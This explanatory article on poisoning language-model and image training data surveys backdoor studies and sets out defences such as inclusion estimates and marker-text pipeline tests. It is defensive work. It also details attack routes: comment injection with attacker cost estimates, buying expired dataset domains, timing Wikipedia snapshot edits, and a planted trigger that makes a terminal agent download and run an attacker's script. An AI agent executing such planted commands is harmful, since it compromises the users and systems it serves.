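# Keeping Poisoned Samples out of Training Data: Deduplication, Trust-Weighted Sampling and C2PA Content Credentials

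## How training data is poisoned and where a data pipeline can stop it

In a training-data poisoning attack, someone plants or alters samples in a machine-learning model's training corpus, the collection of documents or media files it learns from, so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Large language models are vulnerable because developers first train them on billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly copied from the public web. In this stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token. Developers then post-train it on a much smaller set of instructions, sample answers and human preferences to turn it into an assistant. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into the pretraining data, and no developer has the staff to read more than a tiny fraction of what arrives.

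### What attackers want

Some attackers want to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be any word, phrase or pattern the attacker chooses. For example, a chatbot with a backdoor might print gibberish whenever a prompt contains a particular string, but otherwise answer normally. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the testers do not know the trigger.

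An attacker can plant a false belief in a model without needing a trigger to activate it. For example, someone might fill comment threads with praise for one product over its rival, hoping that the model will recommend that product to everybody who asks. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* by injecting text into public discussions. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, a small model of 65 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) preferred the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model of the same size.

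An attacker's least specific aim is to make the model worse in general. For example, they might publish thousands of code files containing small logic errors so that the model writes worse code for all its users.

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates attacks that lower overall performance from backdoors that leave normal accuracy intact. This distinction matters for defence, as later results on dilution show. The survey also sorts defences by when they act. Some remove suspicious samples before training, some limit the influence of bad samples during training, and some inspect or repair the finished model. Everything a corpus builder does belongs to the first group.

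### The route from a web page to a model

A pipeline starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Outsiders have the most opportunity to add poisoned samples at this stage, because they can put up a site, edit a wiki, leave a comment or buy a lapsed domain that a dataset's list of links still points to. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. Many developers instead download a corpus that somebody else has assembled. The dataset's host can then alter the data too, as can anyone who takes over the publisher's account.

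Next, text extraction software strips out menus, markup and advertisements and keeps what looks like the main text. If it discards comments, an attacker's text in a comment section is removed, but text that a page's styling hides from human readers may still get through. Nobody outside the organisation can insert anything new at this stage, but whoever maintains the extractor's code controls the settings that determine which outside text is kept.

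Filtering then discards spam, pages in the wrong language and text that a classifier rates as poor. An outside attacker has to write documents that pass these filters, but an insider can more easily let poisoned documents in by adding one site to a list of approved sources or lowering one threshold.

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. This hinders an attacker who posts one text a thousand times, but does little against one who uses a language model to write a thousand different texts, which now costs very little. One research team generated its poison from 20 technical domains, 500 topics in each domain and 50 writing styles, which makes 500,000 combinations of topic and style.

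The builder then samples the data, choosing how often the model will train on each source. Builders commonly repeat sources they rate highly. If they repeat a source four times, the model also trains on any poisoned sample in it four times. These weights usually sit in a short configuration file, so an insider can change the mix of training data for the whole model by editing one line.

Post-training examples often come from outside contractors, so an attacker could also poison the data by getting hired as one. Researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than they have studied web poisoning. Such an attacker would be well placed, though, because post-training sets are small and their examples are already written as conversations with the finished assistant.

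Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures protect data as it passes between these stages. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a very common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter in a terabyte of text produces a completely different fingerprint, so a builder who recorded the hashes at review can recompute them before training and notice any swap. But a hash does not show who produced it, and an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash can defeat the check. A digital signature addresses both problems. The signer combines the hash with a private key that only they hold, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the result fits both the file and the signer. A valid signature shows who vouched for the data and that it has not changed since, but the data may already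 have been poisoned when it was signed.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor takes

Until 2025, researchers usually stated the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues let an attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of up to 7 billion parameters. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived post-training on sample answers and human preferences, but one that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), Bordt and Pawelczyk replicated the gibberish backdoor and one that makes the model repeat its prompt, using a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens.

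If an attacker has to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the attack looks harder as models grow. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or around 155,000 documents of the length used in the next experiment.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, held the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because it gives the best model for a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each dataset and repeated every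 combination with three random seeds, training 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. To score the attack, the team had each model continue 300 clean prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is, so gibberish scores higher than fluent prose. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

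With 250 documents, models of every size easily passed that mark, with final rises above 200. With 100 documents, none did. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training tokens at the standard ratio and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The attack worked on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger one.

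"Near-constant" allows some variation between models. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, published curves with its summary. In those curves, the smallest model finished with a rise of about 240 under 250 poisoned documents, roughly half the rise in the larger models. Under 500 documents, all four sizes finished with rises between about 355 and 460. In the two largest models, the backdoor began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which fits with a total of 100 being slightly too few.

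Souly and colleagues explain this partly by suggesting that larger models see more clean text but also learn from fewer examples. The trigger's rarity probably matters too. Clean documents almost never contain it, so even another billion of them would do little to change the response to it that the model learns from poisoned documents.

A second set of experiments varied the poisoning rate directly, between 0.1% and 5%. The team resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model with published checkpoints, from the halfway point. They taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. The attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had read, but it needed more of them when many sat in the same batch (the group of samples behind a single update of the model). The team suspects that the model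 has to go through a certain number of successive updates that contain poison.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, gave much the same picture. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo passed 80% success with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The team fitted this curve to those runs:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

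Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a fixed success rate, β depends on n only through log log n, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the β needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The exact form of the formula is not very reliable because, as the paper acknowledges, many others would fit the same points. The paper's fitted formula for pretraining did not contain n at all.

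Clean training after the poison does weaken the backdoor. In one Pythia run the backdoor decayed roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly. In others, which continued on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the rate of decay depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. In fine-tuning, when all the poison came first, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. The sharpest drop came from what the team called simulated alignment, which uses examples where a German question gets an English answer. About 100 of these examples brought the success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. This test favoured the defender because the examples countered exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted. A defender who doesn't know what that behaviour is can't count on choosing the right examples.

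Souly and colleagues did not establish whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. According to Anthropic's summary, nobody knows whether the pattern also holds for larger models, or for more harmful behaviour such as planting flaws in code or bypassing safety guardrails. Earlier work had found such behaviour harder to plant than gibberish output.

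### What the work of 2026 changes

Hu, Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of a harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They pretrained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, an open web corpus. They then post-trained each one, on clean data only, into an agent that types commands into a terminal. The behaviour they planted was typing a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

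The poisoned documents read like changelogs, forum answers and notes on code changes rather than attack transcripts. Each mentioned in passing that a certain trigger calls for a certain command. When they made up 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", and on 10.5% if it was a rare string. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. Benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since poisoned and clean models averaged within a point of each other after pretraining. Larger models were consistently easier to compromise.

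The team then reduced the number of poisoned documents, using only the rare string as a trigger and doing one run at each level. The agent still ran the command on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents and on 0.8% with 50,000, a reversal the team attributes to noise. So 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 used in the earlier study, had a small effect but did not make this harder backdoor reliable. The team did not test small numbers of documents with the file-path trigger, which was much stronger, so its threshold remains unknown.

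False beliefs, by contrast, seem to persist less in larger models. Graf and colleagues found that their smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference after instruction training, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

At least in fine-tuning, an attack's success also depends on which examples are poisoned. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples the same and changed only which examples carried the poison. Across three attack settings on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. They also trained a predictor to find the most effective sets, and it beat the best existing selection methods by 30 percentage points on average. A defender who tests with randomly chosen poison will therefore tend to underestimate a careful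 attacker, and any threshold measured that way, including 250, applies to attackers who put little effort into choosing their examples.

Adding clean data sometimes helps against poisoning in fine-tuning. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that it can weaken the paper's attack if the defender has enough trusted data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied a fine-tuning attack that makes a model respond in German. The attack's success rate first rose and then fell as the poisoned fraction of a fixed-size dataset grew, so lowering that fraction could strengthen the attack. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones lowered the success rate once a batch held fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, the peak success rate of each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with up to 400,000 clean examples added.

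For general damage the answer is much simpler. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality Δ followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the runs. Halving the share divides the damage by 2^a. If the model responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, theory would give a = 2 and halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they drifted with model size and training time. But the damage did depend on the share, so a vandal who wants to make a model worse at everything has to keep pace with the growth of the corpus. Someone planting a simple backdoor does not.

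### Attempts outside the laboratory

In January 2026 a project named Poison Fountain went online with the declared aim of damaging AI systems, which its members consider a threat to humanity. Futurism, citing *The Register*, reported that the project supplies links that website owners can hide in their pages. A crawler that follows them collects an almost endless supply of poisoned text, mainly code with logic errors and other bugs. *The Register*'s source said that the members work for major US AI companies. If that is true, an outsider who poisons web pages may in some cases also be an insider with access to the data pipeline.

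Poison Fountain is meant to cause general damage to models. This kind of damage grows with the share of bad data, so the project needs either very wide adoption or very poor filtering by AI companies. At its launch, nobody could say how many sites would take part or whether AI companies would filter the material out. There is no public evidence that it has altered a deployed model.

A Reddit community called r/poisonai, also founded in January 2026, tries to plant false beliefs in AI models. It had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success came in June, when the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews described this as the model absorbing the group's posts, but the answer's sources suggest that the error came from live search. According to the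 AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page, the answer linked to a fake news article and an unrelated ABC News report. A search assistant that fetches and summarises pages when a user asks a question can repeat a lie without any change to its training. The episode is therefore good evidence that live search can be fooled, but it doesn't show that anybody poisoned the model's training.

Crawlers may still collect the posts for a later training corpus, because Reddit has left them up. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content is "clearly satire".

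### What a defence has to change

Adding clean data reduces general damage, but on the evidence so far it does almost nothing against a backdoor with a rare trigger. If an attacker got 250 documents into a corpus, all 250 are still there after the corpus doubles. A defender does better to judge any measure by what fraction of poisoned items it removes and how much more the attacker must spend on each item that gets through.

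If a measure removes a fraction r of the poison, an attacker who needs k items in the final corpus has to submit k/(1 − r) of them. If k is 250, the attacker has to submit 500 items when the measure removes half of the poison, 2,500 when it removes 90%, and 25,000 when it removes 99%. Two measures that each remove 90% together remove 99%, as long as the items that get past one are no more likely to get past the other. Attackers who write with a particular filter in mind will try to break that condition.

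Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents like those of Souly and colleagues. A filter that catches half of them leaves 250, which is enough for the backdoor to work. It has to catch 80% to leave only 100, the number that failed in every model. This is why Hu and colleagues write that filters need to miss almost nothing. Their own poison reads like ordinary technical prose, the sort of text on which filters do worst.

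The effort an attacker needs to get each poisoned document into the training data matters as much as the share of those documents a defence catches. An attacker can now easily generate 25,000 varied documents with a language model, but it is harder to place them where a crawler will find them, an extractor will keep them and a filter will pass them. Anthropic makes this point in its summary of its own result, noting that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting material into a training set at all, and that someone with one guaranteed page could make that page longer.

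## Estimating how much planted text reaches the corpus

Estimates such as 2,500 submissions for 250 poisoned documents are correct only if every submission reaches the filter. Most don't, because many pages accept no text from outsiders, a crawler may store a page without the planted text, and an extractor may discard that text along with the menus. Measuring these losses before choosing any defence shows a corpus builder which stages already stop most planted text and which barely affect it.

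Graf and colleagues, whose work on planted brand preferences appeared in July 2026, developed a method for this called HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities:

inclusion probability = P(page can be injected) × P(text captured) × P(not filtered)

The inclusion probability is the chance that one attempted injection ends up in the final corpus. It is the product of three factors: the chance that an outsider can add text to the page, the chance that the text is still there after the crawler has saved the page and the extractor has cleaned it, and the chance that the cleaned page passes every filter. If the builder measures each factor only on text that got past the previous stage, the product is correct even when the stages tend to reject the same pages.

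### Comments as a way in

Graf and colleagues applied the method to public comment sections, using 181,857 pages from a late-2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many text corpora are built. The full snapshot contains 2.16 billion pages, all crawled within two weeks (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025, *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Graf and colleagues simulated the comments rather than posting them on live sites, then ran the results through the filters of Dolma 3, a recent version of the open Dolma corpus.

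The team estimated that text could be injected into 3.4% of pages, or about 73 million pages in the whole snapshot. In 100 of the snapshot's 100,000 archive files, they found 372,883 pages with a comment system, 84,429 of which let people comment without creating an account. WordPress ran on 85% of the pages with comments. To check that posting works, the team set up WordPress on their own machines with default settings and submitted comments in three automated ways. All three succeeded without a login.

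A comment submitted through an open form may still not appear. According to WordPress' *Comment moderation*, the software tests each new comment and places any that fail in a queue for the site's owner. Owners can also hold every comment for approval, or list words that cause a comment to be deleted without notice. A saved copy of the page doesn't show these controls, so 3.4% is probably too high. If moderators and spam filters blocked nine comments in ten, the inclusion probability would fall to a tenth of the estimate.

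The second factor was 71.9%. Comments are usually plain text in the page's HTML, so a simple crawler saves them, and the extractor often keeps them as part of the main text, depending partly on its settings. Resiliparse, the extractor used for Dolma 3, has an option to treat comment sections as main content, and *Core functions* lists a similar option for Trafilatura, another common extractor. A builder who does not need comments can cut this factor sharply by turning the option off, but would also lose genuine discussion. The extractor can only remove comment sections it recognises, though, and websites mark them up in many different ways.

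This factor is zero for programmatic advertisements, which automated auctions place on web pages. Anyone can buy them and they appear on a huge number of sites, but an attacker could buy any number without getting a sentence into the corpus. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Nearly 93% were placeholders that stay empty until a browser runs the code that fetches an advertisement, and none held a text advertisement. The team then loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser that ran this code. About three quarters of the slots then held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but everything the team inspected was topic links generated by Google or stray code, not text written by an advertiser. The team left out sponsored articles and advertisements that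 publishers build into their own pages, so the result does not cover them.

### What the filters remove

Only 5.5% of the captured text passed the filters. That figure is itself the product of three survival rates from successive stages:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the language model trained on Dolma 3, describes these filters. Fairly crude rules first drop pages that are on blocklisted sites, too short or too long, full of symbols or repeated text, or not in English. Deduplication follows, and then a classifier scores the remaining pages for quality so that the builder can leave out the worst. The rules reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and deduplication reduced those to 9.7 billion, so about 3.8% of ordinary documents remained before the quality selection.

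The two percentages come from different sets of pages, but they are close enough to suggest that injected comments are filtered out no more often than web text in general. The filters score whole documents, and a two-sentence comment barely changes the score of a long page. This may also explain why rewriting the comments did not significantly increase their survival, even though Graf and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise them over several rounds, telling it each time which versions had survived. Comments could also pass despite false content, as did one claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia.

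### From a percentage to a number of pages

Multiplying the three factors gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, a difference too small to affect any decision. For the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, an attacker would need about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempted pages

Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million attempts, and this figure is near the lower end. A person could not realistically comment on 190,000 pages by hand, but a program could do so with modest effort.

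The number of comments the attacker has to post is much smaller. Of 190,000 pages chosen at random, about 6,500 would accept a comment. The extractor would keep the comment on about 4,600 of those, and roughly 250 would get through the filters. But attackers don't have to choose pages at random. Common Crawl's archive is public, so they can search it for open comment forms just as the researchers did. The first factor then rises from 0.034 to nearly 1, leaving

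250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 comments

This is the better number for a builder planning for a determined attacker. It assumes that the sites publish the comments and that the crawler returns to those pages.

The estimate may also overstate the threat. The threshold of 250 comes from documents of about 1,700 tokens each that were mostly poison. A comment is usually far shorter, and most of the page around it is clean. Nobody has shown that 250 comments would plant the same backdoor. Moderators might also mistake comments made of random tokens, like the gibberish in that experiment, for spam, so the survival rate for fluent comments may be too high for them.

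### What the surviving text did to models

Graf and colleagues tried to plant brand preferences in models of five sizes, using three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. Building on an attack from *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, they wrote 20 short claims for each pair. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They measured how often each model preferred the name that the claims favoured, before and after instruction tuning.

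Clean models chose the favoured name 51% to 57% of the time. The table gives the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Before tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
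| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the larger models were more sensitive to small amounts of poison. At the lowest rate, the shift was 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest. Cutting the poison a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%, reduced the effect on the largest model by only about two fifths.

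Larger models tended to lose more of the preference in tuning, most clearly at the highest rate. At the lowest rate, all the shifts were small and there was no steady decline with model size. The 709-million-parameter model kept more of the preference at the lowest rate than at the highest, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.

The claims in the table were written as exchanges between a user and an assistant, which would look odd under a blog post and be easy to filter. The team also tried plain question-and-answer labels and no labels. At 0.1% poison, every format shifted the untuned models by 17 to 21 points. After tuning, the version without labels, which looks most like a real comment, had no measurable effect on the largest model.

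These rates are also hard to reach in a large corpus. The final Dolma 3 training mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 59 million. At 100 tokens per comment, an attacker would have to post around 15 million comments for about 590,000 to survive. That means commenting on about one in five of the open pages in the December snapshot. If planting a belief depends on the share of tokens, doing it through comment spam is much harder than the 6,300 comments for a backdoor might suggest. The attack is easier against a smaller corpus, such as one in a language with little text online.

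### How far the answer depends on the pipeline

Other pipelines can treat the same text very differently from Dolma 3. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran text from Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty material to crawlers, through rebuilt versions of three public pipelines. DCLM-baseline kept 0.1% of it, FineWeb 13.0% and C4 50.8%. For 250 of these documents to reach the corpus, crawlers would need to collect about 500 under C4, 1,900 under FineWeb and 250,000 under DCLM-baseline.

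DCLM-baseline did better because it is very strict, not because it recognised the errors. It kept only 0.2% of a raw sample of Common Crawl. Most of the Poison Fountain text it removed failed a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, and this rule removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate.

Page layout also affected how many pages passed the filters. The team copied the page format of a crawler trap, a site that feeds crawlers an endless supply of generated pages, and filled it with computer-generated text. The FineWeb filters kept 91.9% of these pages, but only 16.4% when the paragraphs had no closing punctuation. Someone who controls a whole page can make changes like this to get far more pages through the filters, but a commenter controls only a small part of someone else's page. A corpus builder therefore needs separate estimates for comments and whole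 pages.

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) found that the pages surviving a fixed set of filters can differ substantially between extractors. Combining the output of several extractors increased DCLM-baseline's token count by up to 71%. Doing this to gain data probably also gives planted text more chances to get in, so builders who do it should measure the combined pipeline rather than any one extractor.

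At least one such estimate has been checked against a real corpus. Zhang and colleagues searched the published FineWeb data for pages from Nepenthes, a crawler trap. Two of the 2025 crawls behind FineWeb had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and the team's rebuilt filters kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages. At that rate, about one of the 36 should have reached the published data, and they found exactly one. The sample is tiny, but it shows that generated junk can get from a website into a released training set, and that a rebuilt pipeline can predict roughly how much gets through.

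Companies with private crawlers and filters may get quite different results. Common Crawl, for example, saves pages without running their code, while a crawler that uses a full browser also collects comments that load later. Some builders also have a language model rewrite web pages before training, which can remove planted text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting destroyed most gibberish but left most fluent claims intact.

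### Repeating the estimate with marker text

A team can test its own pipeline, without needing to put anything on a live website, by adding harmless, recognisable text to saved copies of web pages and counting how much of it reaches the corpus.

1. Draw a random sample of raw pages from the crawl that feeds the corpus. Pages from a finished corpus won't do, because they have already passed somebody's filters. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the FineWeb filters kept 84.8% of pages from FineWeb itself and 8.7% of raw pages.
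2. Count the pages that accept text from strangers. Check some of them by hand, since software that looks for comment forms will make mistakes. This gives the first factor.
3. Write a different marker for each page. An invented fact in ordinary prose works better than a code such as "XJ-4471", which a filter might treat as junk.
4. Insert each marker where a real comment would appear, using the site's own comment markup. An extractor may treat the same sentence differently if it sits in the article.
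5. Run the marked pages, and an unmarked copy of each, through separate test runs with the production settings. If both copies disappear, the marker was not the reason.
6. Search for the markers after every stage and record how many remain. Keep the extractor's version and comment setting with the results, because a change to either can make them out of date.
7. Delete the marked pages before anyone builds the training set.

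Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, offer a good template for the markers. They wrote passages about things that do not exist, such as a "Heritage Pie" from Argentina made with pheasant and okra, so that copyright holders could tell whether a model had trained on their work. In their tests, a standard filter for repeated passages removed about half of the markers that used identical text, but missed differently worded passages about the pie. A team that reuses one sentence everywhere will mostly learn how its pipeline handles copies, which a careful attacker would avoid making.

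In the same work, small models reliably learned the invented facts when 100 million tokens of training data included 256 or more passages about the pie. The last step matters because a forgotten batch of markers could have the effect of a minor poisoning attack on the team's own model.

When testing deduplication on a sample of a few thousand pages, the team should compare the sample with the index of the full corpus. Most of a page's duplicates are elsewhere in the crawl, so comparing the sampled pages only with each other will remove too little and overestimate how much planted text survives.

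The sample can be fairly small if the team measures the factors separately. The relative error of a survival rate is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of markers that survive, so an error of 10% requires about 100 survivors. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, that would take 77,000 random pages. If the team inserts markers only into pages that accept comments, about 4% should survive, and 2,500 pages are enough. Pages from one website tend to pass or fail together, so the team should take only a few from each. If no markers survive on 3,000 independent pages, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

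The team cannot tell from a test on saved pages how many comments the sites would have blocked. It can try different moderation settings on its own site or ask website operators for their rejection rates. Without such figures, it is safer to assume every comment gets through and treat the result as an upper estimate.

### A yardstick for comparing defences

Since builders repeat some documents and skip others, a comparison of defences that act at different stages should estimate how many times the model will read poisoned text:

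expected poisoned exposures = attempts × inclusion probability × sampling weight × passes over the data

The sampling weight is the average number of times an included item appears in one pass through the training data. With 190,000 attempts, an inclusion probability of 0.13%, a weight of 1 and a single pass, training should include about 250 poisoned items. The weight can change this number considerably. In an example from *Olmo 3*, the builder drops the 40% of documents with the lowest quality scores and uses the top 5% seven times. If all 250 items were on pages in that top group, poisoned items would appear about 1,750 times.

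This estimate can easily count the same effect twice. If the inclusion probability already accounts for pages dropped by the quality step, the weight should be an average over only the remaining pages. The weight should also include repeats written into the training mix, so that only further runs through the whole mix count as passes. Seven readings of one document may have less effect than one reading each of seven different documents, which is closer to what Souly and colleagues tested, so it helps to record the number of distinct poisoned items as well as the number of exposures.

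The builder will almost never know how many attempts an attacker has made, but this doesn't matter when comparing two versions of a pipeline, because the number is the same for both. If a change halves the inclusion probability but doubles the weight of the pages that get through, the expected exposure stays the same however many comments the attacker posts.

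## Collecting web data so that it cannot be swapped after review

An inclusion estimate applies to the pages a builder tested, which may change before the model trains on them. Months or years can pass between one person reviewing a web source and another downloading it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two attacks that exploit such delays without requiring the attacker to break into a computer. In split-view poisoning, the attacker takes over a web address that a dataset already lists and changes what it serves. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a public page just before a scheduled copy, so that the copy includes the edit even if a moderator soon removes it from the page.

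### Buying a domain that a dataset still lists

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption, and users download the images themselves. This avoids some copyright and privacy problems and saves the publisher a great deal of storage, since the five billion images listed in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes. But two people who download the same dataset a year apart can get different images.

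Split-view poisoning takes four steps:

1. A publisher crawls the web, pairs the address of each image with a caption and releases the list.
2. The owner of a listed domain stops paying the renewal fee, and the name goes back on sale.
3. The attacker searches the list for expired domains and buys the ones that host the most images per dollar, or the ones whose captions suit the attack.
4. The attacker puts new images at the old addresses, and everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives them.

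The attacker does not need to know when anyone will download the data. However, the attacker cannot change the captions, because they are in the publisher's list.

To measure how much of this data was on domains that were for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. The last column shows the minimum share of images that an attacker could control for $1,000.

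| Dataset | Images | Released | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 60,000 | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
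| COYO-700M | 747 million | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1.27 billion | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2.27 billion | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.32 billion | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

The paper's text gives a slightly different range for the last column, 0.02% to 0.79%. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to expire. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its publisher spent collecting it.

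An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year at July 2023 prices. Far fewer images were enough to do harm. The team trained an image-recognition model on a private copy of the dataset in which they had replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the total. All the replaced images came from domains that were for sale. The model gave six of ten target pictures the wrong label the team had chosen. In a second test, a safety filter built on the model classed about 90% of the chosen harmless pictures as unsafe.

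People still download these old lists. The team bought six expired domains from each dataset, set them to return only error messages, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M, only one domain with more than ten listed images had both a new owner and visibly different pictures, and that owner was a speculator showing advertisements. A search of LAION-400M also found nothing malicious, although the team could inspect only a few thousand of its 5.6 million domains.

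Text corpora such as FineWeb are less exposed because they distribute the text itself. But a builder can recreate the problem by approving a list of websites in spring and crawling them in autumn.

### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot

Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so an edit made at a random time has little chance of reaching a training corpus. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site, so corpus builders normally download snapshots, called dumps, from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs it. But if a bad edit is in place when the snapshot program copies an article, it stays in that snapshot permanently.

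When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, snapshots of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in a fixed order and at almost the same speed every time. An attacker could therefore predict when a program would reach a given article:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the last snapshot reached the article − start of the last snapshot)

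If the last snapshot reached an article five hours after it started, the next one will reach it after about five hours too. Wikimedia publishes when each snapshot starts but not when it copies each article. An attacker can narrow down the copy time by checking which edits to neighbouring articles the last snapshot included. Most predicted copy times were within about 30 minutes of the team's best estimate of the true time, which had an average uncertainty of up to 27 minutes.

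The attacker has to make the edit before the program reaches the page, but late enough that nobody reverts it first. In 18 months of edit history, the team found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They combined these delays with the timing errors and estimated that 6.5% of timed edits would end up in the snapshot.

The team allowed one attempt per article and used pessimistic values wherever the copying time was uncertain, which makes this estimate too low. They also chose the best moment to edit with hindsight and ignored bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, which makes it too high. They made no edits themselves, so the delays before reversion come from ordinary reverted edits. A plausible false sentence in an article with little activity might last much longer.

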